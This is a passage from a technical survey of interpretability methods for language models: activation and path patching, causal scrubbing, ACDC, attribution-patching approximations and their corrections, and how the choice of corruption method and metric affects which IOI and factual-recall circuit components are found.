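The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search. The search repeatedly drew a few heads at random and removed the one that made the most difference. The 26-head circuit stayed closer to the model than the 13-head circuit did on random sets and whole classes. But the greedy search found sets for which the larger circuit differed from the model by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 13-head circuit had similarly large gaps under this search, so the larger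 circuit was not clearly better on the hardest test.

The sets that exposed these gaps contained heads from several classes. One had two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. The researchers could not interpret these sets, so they could tell from the test that something was missing, but not what it was.

Every head passed the minimality test, but the requirement was mild. The smallest effects, for two Backup Name Movers, were about 1% of the original logit difference, and the researchers could choose a favourable *K* for each head. The criterion also ignores the direction of the effect. Head 9.6 counts as necessary even though removing it, with 9.9 and 10.0 already gone, improved the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

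The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary something, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% before. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The prediction depends only on the idea that the model detects a repeated name, so its success is stronger evidence for that idea than for the roles assigned to individual heads.

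### Causal scrubbing

Mean ablation tests whether the heads outside a circuit matter, but not whether the heads inside it do what researchers think they do. Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Researchers first state a hypothesis about which parts of the network matter and what each represents. They then replace activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

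Their illustration is a network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether either is, and C is irrelevant. On the input 5, 6, 7, the test can replace A's activation with the one from 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also greater than 3 and the other two numbers should not affect A. It can replace C's activation with one from any input.

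The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each important component, it draws a random input on which the component should represent the same thing, then repeats the process for whatever feeds into that component. Irrelevant components get activations from unrelated inputs. All the replacements happen in one run, which may combine activations from dozens of inputs. The researchers then compare the network's average performance under these replacements with its normal performance.

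Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. Versions of a hypothesis about three of its heads recovered between 72% and 88% of the performance, and the more detailed versions scored lower. On this scale, 100% is the network's normal loss (its average prediction error), and 0% is its loss when the correct labels are shuffled. Shuffling greatly raises the loss of a network that is nearly always confident and right, so predictions can be poor even at a score of 72%.

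Variengien, one of the researchers who found the IOI circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it. When he allowed MLPs on every path, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, compared with the 87% from the faithfulness test. It kept 22% when he allowed only direct connections between heads in the circuit. The results varied so much between prompts that the standard deviations were larger than the averages.

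Variengien gave two reasons for the lower scores. Resampled activations do more damage here than averages do, and causal scrubbing tests individual paths, whereas the faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads. In the faithfulness test, a Name Mover can receive the correct output of an Induction head by a route that the circuit diagram doesn't include, but causal scrubbing cuts that route. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but he did not think the results were low enough to overturn the paper's claims. In his view, the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, though many other paths also matter.

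Passing a causal scrubbing test does not prove a hypothesis either. Redwood Research points out that a hypothesis can score too well if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the Negative Name Movers. The test also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later said that the method's main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. He suspects that few researchers adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

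### Hypotheses about sets of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths through a network. A hypothesis specifies which paths are important. To test it, researchers run the important paths on the original input and all the others on a different input. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should stay the same. This is a simpler form of causal scrubbing that doesn't involve a hypothesis about what any component represents.

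The method starts by writing out the network's formula with a separate copy of the input for each path. Take a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. Numbering the copies gives

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, the experimenter changes only *x*₃. Patching the whole output of *f*₀ would also change *x*₁.

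The average change in the output over many pairs of inputs is the hypothesis's unexplained effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare it with the change when no path is important:

proportion explained = 1 − (unexplained effect ÷ total effect)

They take the size of the change on each example before averaging. The IOI faithfulness score compares two averages, so a circuit that scores too high on some prompts and too low on others can appear accurate.

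They used this measure to test the standard account of induction heads in a small network with two attention layers and no MLPs. In that account, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, and the induction head uses this information to find the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. The induction head's queries and values should need only the tokens themselves. The researchers allowed just these paths, measured the loss on ordinary web text, and then added paths where the hypothesis failed.

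| Paths counted as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| With information about the same token from other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| With matching on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| With paths that let one head repeat earlier tokens in any context | 73.5% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the last set of paths after looking at individual errors. With only the first three sets, the network was worse at predicting names such as "Newport" that had already appeared, even where there was no repeated sequence to continue. They concluded that one of the two induction heads also did something simpler, repeating earlier tokens, which they called parroting. Redwood Research had found a similar shortfall with causal scrubbing, where a simple account of induction recovered 35% of the performance and a more detailed one recovered 86%.

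The measure tests whether the chosen paths are sufficient, so a hypothesis can score highly without including every path the network uses. For example, if a network decides by a majority vote of identical components, any majority of them explains 100% of the behaviour. The faithfulness score can miss redundant parts in the same way.

Writing these hypotheses by hand also took a lot of work and some knowledge of what to expect. As a first step towards automation, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes number ranges after prompts such as "The organization estimates that 20-". They ranked the model's heads by their individual effects and added them to a hypothesis in that order. The first two heads explained 72.8% of the behaviour, and the first eight explained 98.0%.

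## Automated searches and gradient approximations

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built hypotheses by adding heads in order of importance. Also in 2023, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated most of the patching in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They divided circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour, with prompts and a measure for it; choosing which units of the model to study; and patching repeatedly to remove whatever doesn't matter. Their program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), carries out the third step. It takes the researcher's choices from the first two steps as settings, so the circuit it returns depends on them.

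### How ACDC removes connections

ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output, which gives about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The researcher supplies a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ.

1. Start with every edge in the circuit and store the activations from the corrupted prompts.
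2. Go to the model's output and consider the edges leading into it one at a time.
3. Give the edge its corrupted value, run the original prompts, and compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the new ones.
4. If removing this edge has raised the divergence by less than τ, leave it corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move back to the next component and repeat until no components are left.

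With *G* for the full model, *H* for the current circuit and *H*′ for that circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

KL(*G*, *H*′) − KL(*G*, *H*) < τ

Because removed edges stay corrupted, each test depends on earlier decisions. Suppose a model computes 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*), which is 1 if either *x* or *y* is 1. When both are 1, corrupting the first input to 0 doesn't change the output, so ACDC drops it and then has to keep the second. The circuit contains only one of the two inputs, and the order of the search determines which. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny model and also found that the order affected their results on induction.

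### Recovering known circuits

The researchers tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits others had already worked out by hand. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit found by hand, and recovered all five of that circuit's component types.

On the IOI task, ACDC found a circuit with nine heads at a threshold of 0.0575. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but none were Negative Name Movers. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the Negative Name Movers, but it also included heads outside the known circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

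To compare settings across all thresholds, they plotted the share of the reference circuit's edges that ACDC found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for a random ranking. They drew the curve pessimistically between data points, so a score slightly below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that ACDC did worse than chance. In the table's docstring task, a small model predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

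| Measure | Replacement value | Docstring | Greater-Than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Task's own measure | Corrupted prompt | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.906 | 0.701 | 0.539 |

The task-specific measure was the logit difference for the docstring and IOI tasks and a difference in probabilities for Greater-Than. The successful 68-edge search used that probability difference, so a good result at one threshold is weak evidence of how a measure performs at others.

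Corrupting a Negative Name Mover raises the logit difference, so ACDC discarded these heads at every threshold when logit difference was the metric. Some IOI circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. KL divergence, by contrast, penalises departures from the model's predictions in either direction.

Replacing activations with zeros worked worse than replacing them with corrupted activations in these three tasks, but it gave perfect recovery in two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Corrupted activations scored only 0.679 and 0.200 in those models. The correct circuit was certain only in these two models, because people had identified the other reference circuits and might have missed edges or included extra ones.

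On the docstring task, ACDC found 34 edges at a threshold of 0.095, closely matching the 37 in the hand-made circuit. Run on their own, both circuits favoured the wrong answer, with average logit differences of −1.7 and −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. At a lower threshold of 0.005, ACDC found 258 edges with a logit difference of 0.58. The circuit that best matched the human explanation was therefore much worse at reproducing the model's behaviour.

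### Estimating patches from gradients

The nine-head IOI search took eight minutes on one high-end GPU, and some larger searches on GPT-2 small took hours. Testing individual neurons in larger models takes far more computation. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

Nanda's attribution patching replaces these separate runs with an estimate. Let *L*(*a*) be the output measure when a component has activation *a*, and let δ be the change that a patch makes to *a*. A Taylor expansion gives

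*L*(*a* + δ) − *L*(*a*) = δ·∇*L*(*a*) + ½δᵀ*H*δ + smaller terms

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, or slope, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For denoising, the estimate is therefore

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient in the corrupted run

For noising, the experimenter swaps the two activations and takes the gradient in the clean run.

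One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every possible single patch. Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so the total compute is about four forward passes. Patching every head in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, so the estimate is about 30,000 times faster.

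The estimate fails when the slope at the starting point poorly predicts the rest of the change. In a hypothetical example, a head divides its attention between two positions, and the output measure equals its weight on the first. That weight is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*s*), where *s* is the first position's attention score minus the second's. In the clean run, *s* is 6 and the weight is 0.998; in the corrupted run, *s* is −2 and the weight is 0.119.

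Patching the corrupted *s* into the clean run lowers the output by 0.878. But at *s* = 6 the weight is close to its maximum, so the slope is only 0.0025. The estimate is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02, which makes a component responsible for nearly the whole change appear irrelevant. Patching the clean *s* into the corrupted run raises the output by the same 0.878. The slope at *s* = −2 is 0.105, so the estimate is 0.84, close to the true effect.

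Nanda compared estimated and exact patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for small activations, such as the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, and for most whole layers, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP.

Layer normalisation explains part of the failure. It rescales the residual stream to a fixed size, so a tiny change along the stream's existing direction doesn't affect the result, making the gradient in that direction zero. A small patch is usually almost perpendicular to the stream and avoids this problem. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and much of it may lie in the direction where the gradient is zero. Nanda had expected the estimate to be nearly perfect close to the final layer, but it failed there too.

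He recommended using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then running exact patches on the highest-ranked components. The exact patches would reveal false positives, but a component with a wrongly low estimate might never be tested this way.

### Edge attribution patching

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and keeps the *k* edges with scores largest in magnitude. It recovered the reference circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

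EAP can't use KL divergence, the measure that had worked best for ACDC. The divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched run, so every gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the docstring task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact patching effects, and Syed and colleagues found that they tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Rough estimates can still separate important edges from unimportant ones, and the benchmark measured agreement with manually identified circuits, not with exact patching. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

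### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues focused AtP\* on components that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant. One cause of this error is saturated attention, as in the example above. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after a change to a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the correct value, −0.878. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

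The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. For example, a component with a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9 has a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component drops far down the ranking.

To disrupt such cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a factual-recall test on the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, this recovered three neurons that the basic method had badly underrated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected under cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its low rank needs another explanation. Blocking layers helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts,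 since effects that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another.

Kramár and colleagues also propose patching random groups of the remaining components after the top-ranked ones have been patched exactly. The experimenter uses the results to put a statistical bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

### Integrated gradients

A different correction measures the slope at several points. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) blended the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five proportions and averaged the gradients. They called the method EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of input words. In the attention example, averaging the slope at five points between the two values of *s* gives an estimate of −0.78, much closer to −0.878 than the original estimate of −0.02. The blended prompts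 also have nonzero gradients for KL divergence, so researchers can use that measure again.

Earlier tests had counted how many of the components found by a search were also in a reference circuit. Hanna and colleagues instead measured faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 1 was the full model's performance and 0 was its performance on corrupted prompts. EAP-IG scored about 0.1 higher than EAP on small Greater-Than circuits and at least 0.2 higher on naming a capital city's country. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

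On IOI, circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6 when the researchers used the logit difference. EAP-IG's errors were also not consistently smaller than EAP's. Its advantage came from ranking a few critical edges correctly, which may not show up in an average error over 32,491 edges.

### Second-order errors

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the term ½δᵀ*H*δ that attribution patching leaves out. They traced most of the error for a neuron to later parts of the network, because the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own function produced errors above 750%.

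Their correction calculates the missing term with one extra backward pass for each component. If the patch is large, they divide it into steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each step. In the attention example, the one-step correction changes the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, while five steps give −0.92.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

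| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. It barely reduced the error on factual recall, so the second-order term seems to explain little of the error there, although the paper generally attributes the error to that term.

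These errors can change which heads are included in a circuit. Head 4.11, which belongs to the known IOI circuit, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components whose second-order term is large relative to the original estimate. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

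These figures make the case for the correction look stronger than it is, because the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes for each component. Patching the component exactly takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Once a researcher has a short list of doubtful heads, patching them directly seems better.

### Variation between circuits

Even exact patching scores can produce unstable circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that an edge's effect varied widely between prompts.

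The average can still be reliable despite this variation. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. But a circuit search keeps or drops each edge based on its score, so small differences near the cutoff can change which edges are kept.

Méloux and colleagues tested the whole procedure on three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B). They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the search on each. They also varied the wording of the prompts, the strength of the noise, the way of averaging scores, and the choice between EAP and EAP-IG. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common would score 60 ÷ 140, or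 0.43.

Nearly every source of variation produced substantially different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. The gradient estimates added to the variation already present in the exact scores.

One response is to repeat the search on many altered copies of the dataset and keep only components that appear often enough. *Certified Circuits* (2026) did this for image classifiers, and each run searched 1,000 copies of the dataset with random deletions. Across 40 runs for each of 100 image classes, the circuits from different runs had an average overlap of 0.973. Some of this agreement is expected because each run combines so many searches, and it doesn't show that the circuit would stay the same under a different measure or replacement value.

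*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from analyses that made different but defensible choices. Even between circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in which band of layers was most responsible for the behaviour, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching size.

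## The 2023 test of corruption methods and metrics

By 2023, researchers were corrupting prompts in different ways and scoring patches with different metrics, and it was unclear how much their findings depended on these choices. In September 2023, Zhang and Nanda published what they believed was the first systematic comparison. They took behaviours that others had studied, changed one part of the procedure at a time, and checked whether the same components still appeared important. They presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

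### Design of the comparison

The experiments compared Gaussian noising with symmetric token replacement, probability with logit difference and KL divergence, and restoring a window of layers with restoring one layer at a time. All the experiments used denoising.

For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted prompt. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49.0% and an average logit difference of 6.85. For noising, Zhang and Nanda added noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens, at the same strength Meng and colleagues had used.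 They then restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, usually five neighbouring layers at a time.

For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on 500 prompts. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they corrupted only the second "John". They either replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or added noise to its embedding. They then restored the output of each of the 144 attention heads in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

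To calculate the logit difference under noise, the researchers borrowed the wrong answer from the matching replacement prompt.

The two-standard-deviation rule avoids judging plots by eye, but its threshold depends on how widely the effects vary across heads. A few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation and can keep heads with moderate effects off the list. A head can also drop off the list because its effect changed slightly, so similar measurements can produce different lists.

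### Factual recall and arithmetic

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with noise, the effect of restoring MLPs at the last subject token peaked clearly around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found their peak. The peak was barely visible when Zhang and Nanda used replacement instead, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The same difference appeared in GPT-2 large, which is smaller than GPT-2 XL.

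One possible reason is that noise removes more information. Honus Wagner and Don Shula are both sportsmen, so replacing one name with the other keeps the information that the subject is a sportsman, which noise hides. Some of the MLPs' effect under noise could therefore come from restoring general information about the subject that replacement doesn't remove.

Zhang and Nanda also studied addition, subtraction and multiplication in GPT-J. Each prompt contained two solved examples and a third problem to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem and restored one MLP at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times as concentrated under replacement as under noise, whereas for facts noise had produced the sharper peak. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

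Zhang and Nanda warned that noise could conceivably lead to illusory results, but they did not claim that results from noising are illusory or inflated. They recommended symmetric replacement whenever possible and accepted noise as an alternative when a prompt has no suitable substitute or the substitute has a different number of tokens.

### Heads detected in the IOI circuit

The table lists the heads that each combination detected. "Helpful" heads raised performance when restored, and "harmful" heads lowered it.

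| Corruption | Metric | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
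| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every detected head belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, and four heads (5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7) appear in every row. But no combination detected more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads, and all missed two of the three Name Movers, 9.6 and 10.0. Zhang and Nanda concluded that Wang and colleagues had needed path patching and extensive manual inspection to find the full circuit.

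Results on two other tasks also partly agreed. When a small model predicted variable names in Python documentation, heads 3.0 and 3.6 stood out under every combination and usually had the largest effects, but the weaker heads varied.

In the Greater-Than task, replacement picked out heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, which earlier studies had also found, while noise gave a scattered pattern. Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, but in their logit difference results, three of the five helpful heads found by replacement (7.10, 9.1 and 10.4) also appear under noise. A more serious problem is that noise adds heads whose apparent role depends on the metric. Head 6.1 looks helpful under probability or KL divergence but harmful under logit difference.

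### Evidence that noise disturbs the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspected that adding noise to embeddings removes information but also disrupts the model's normal computation, because such embeddings don't occur in its training. They gave three pieces of evidence from the IOI task and called this evidence tentative.

Head 0.10, a Duplicate Token head, normally helps the model detect that "John" appears twice, but it appeared harmful when noise was used as the corruption. The head is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly. Its usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappeared.

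The two corruption methods also affected the Name Movers differently. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average attention weight of 0.58 to the indirect object, "Mary". Replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names' roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John".

This split is weak evidence of a malfunction, because a working mechanism might also divide attention roughly equally between the two names when it lacks information about which one is repeated.

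The third experiment deals with this objection by putting the missing information back. The S-Inhibition heads normally supply the Name Movers with information about which name to avoid, so restoring their clean activations should be enough to repair the answer. After replacement, the normalised logit difference reached 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noising, it reached only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention did not return to normal. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise also corrupts information that reaches the Name Movers by other routes. A researcher who used noise would underestimate how much the S-Inhibition heads can do by themselves.

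### The floor under probability

With replacement as the corruption method, the probability metric failed to detect head 11.10, one of the two Negative Name Movers, although logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. This happened because "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching a head could lower that average by at most 0.03 before it reached zero.

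The average effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the threshold for a harmful head at

0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

A harmful head therefore had to reduce the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to less than 0.003 to be detected. Head 11.10 went undetected even though it cut the probability by almost three quarters, to about 0.008 (an effect of −0.022).

A helpful head can reach the threshold much more easily than a harmful one. If every prompt started at a probability of exactly 0.03 and only the logit for "Mary" changed, a harmful head would have to lower that logit by about 2.3 to be detected, while a helpful head would have to raise it by only about 0.8.

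Stronger corruption makes the problem worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones in the ABC prompts, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then failed to detect either Negative Name Mover, but logit difference could still detect both. Adding noise to the second "John" left the probability of "Mary" at 0.13, which explains why the probability metric detected both heads in that condition.

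The floor effect is specific to denoising, in which an experimenter patches clean activations into the corrupted run. If the experimenter instead patches corrupted activations into the clean run, the probability of "Mary" starts at about 0.48 and can rise or fall substantially.

The floor can also distort a comparison between corruption methods. The average logit difference on the factual prompts was 6.85. Replacement reverses the preferred answer, so the corrupted run starts at −6.85. Suppose noise leaves the model undecided, at 0, and the two answers are the only tokens. A patch that closes a fifth of the gap to the clean run then raises the right answer's probability by 1.5 percentage points under replacement and by 30 points under noise. The effect would look twenty times as large under noise, although the normalised logit difference is the same. This can't explain the whole contrast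 in factual recall, because the peak was also weaker under replacement when Zhang and Nanda used logit difference.

Other metrics based on probability distort results in their own ways. Stolfo and colleagues, who had studied arithmetic in GPT-J, divided the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak that this metric gives when the prompt is corrupted by replacement, and traced it to the tiny denominator. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 scores 10, while an equal rise from 0.100 to 0.110 scores 0.1.

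Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference, partly because it ignores heads that raise the logits of all names equally. They generally advised against probability because it can miss harmful components. They considered KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits because it accounts for the model's whole output.

### Effects at different subject tokens

The metric also affected which token appeared to matter most in factual recall. Meng and colleagues had emphasised the last token of the subject. To test this, Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every position in GPT-2 XL, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

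| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measuring effects by probability made the last token look more important under both kinds of corruption. With noise corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token. In GPT-J, using probability also put more emphasis on the last token.

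Using replacement instead of noise weakened the evidence for Meng and colleagues' claim that middle layers are special, but it gave higher ratios for the last subject token, the other part of their account. Changing the metric to logit difference weakened the evidence for that token under either corruption method.

Converting logits to probabilities involves an exponential, which probably exaggerates the contrast between positions. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can make probability plots of patching effects look too sharp.

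### Windows and single layers

Meng and colleagues had restored ten MLP layers together because restoring a single layer had little effect. Zhang and Nanda patched each layer separately and summed the effects over the same layers to see what restoring them together added. If layers contribute independently, the sum should equal the effect of restoring them together.

With the original combination of noise corruption and the probability metric, patching a window of layers together gave a higher peak than summing the effects of patching each layer alone. The peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15. With the other combinations of metric and corruption method, the window's peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum's.

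Zhang and Nanda offered two explanations. Restoring neighbouring layers together may stop corrupted information from passing through the window, or the layers may jointly carry out a step that none can complete alone.

The probability scale can produce the same pattern without any cooperation between layers. Suppose that the right answer starts at 5% and that patching each of five layers adds 0.4 to its logit, with the other logits fixed. Each patch alone raises the probability by 2.3 percentage points, so the five separate effects sum to 11.4 points. Patching all five layers together raises it by 23 points, about twice that sum. The ratios of 1.40 to 1.75 are therefore not good evidence of cooperation by themselves. The results with logit difference are more informative because that metric doesn't have this particular distortion.

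The resulting advice was to start with single layers and use windows only when individual effects seem small. A result from a window applies to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

Li and Janson found that a different kind of corruption can make the effects of single layers easier to detect. In GPT-2 XL, they replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant trained for the component under test, instead of adding noise. They then measured how much of the probability lost through corruption was recovered by restoring parts of the model. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 together at the last token recovered 42.6% with the trained constant, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. In layers they considered probably unimportant, the average was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone.

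Li and Janson trained the constant to make the patched run as accurate as possible, which favours high peaks. But this training doesn't explain the lower values in the other layers, which are better evidence that noise blurs the result. Noise also gave less concentrated effects than an alternative here, unlike in Zhang and Nanda's experiments on facts.

Starting with single layers also has a cost, because some mechanisms look identical until an experimenter changes two components at once. Suppose component B copies component A, and both equal 1 on the clean prompt. One hypothesis is that the score is A + B. Another is that it is

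A + B + (A − 1) × (B − A)

Patching A changes B to the same value, so B − A is zero. Patching B leaves A at 1, so A − 1 is zero. The two hypotheses make the same prediction whenever only one variable is patched. Their predictions differ if the experimenter sets A to 0 and holds B at 1, because the first then gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They examined 185 runs, each with a pair of attention layers. Patching one layer at a time always detected at least some of the kind of interaction they studied. But in 171 runs, the interaction's mean square was more than ten times as large when they patched both layers together.

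Separate measurements can still be adequate in a particular circuit. When Kadu and colleagues changed an S-Inhibition head in the IOI circuit and set a Name Mover's output directly, the Name Mover's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory.

### The choice of token to corrupt

In their main IOI experiments, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and missed most of the Name Movers. In another experiment, they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" and left the second "John" unchanged. For the replacement method, they substituted two unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, John gave a drink to".

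| Corruption | Metric | Helpful heads | Harmful heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| Noise | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

Five of the six combinations found all three Name Movers, but none found the S-Inhibition heads. This fits the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to these heads. If only the second "John" changes, "Mary" is still in the prompt, so heads that direct attention to the right name can restore the answer. If "Mary" is missing from the prompt, directing attention helps little, and the answer has to come from a head that carries the name itself.

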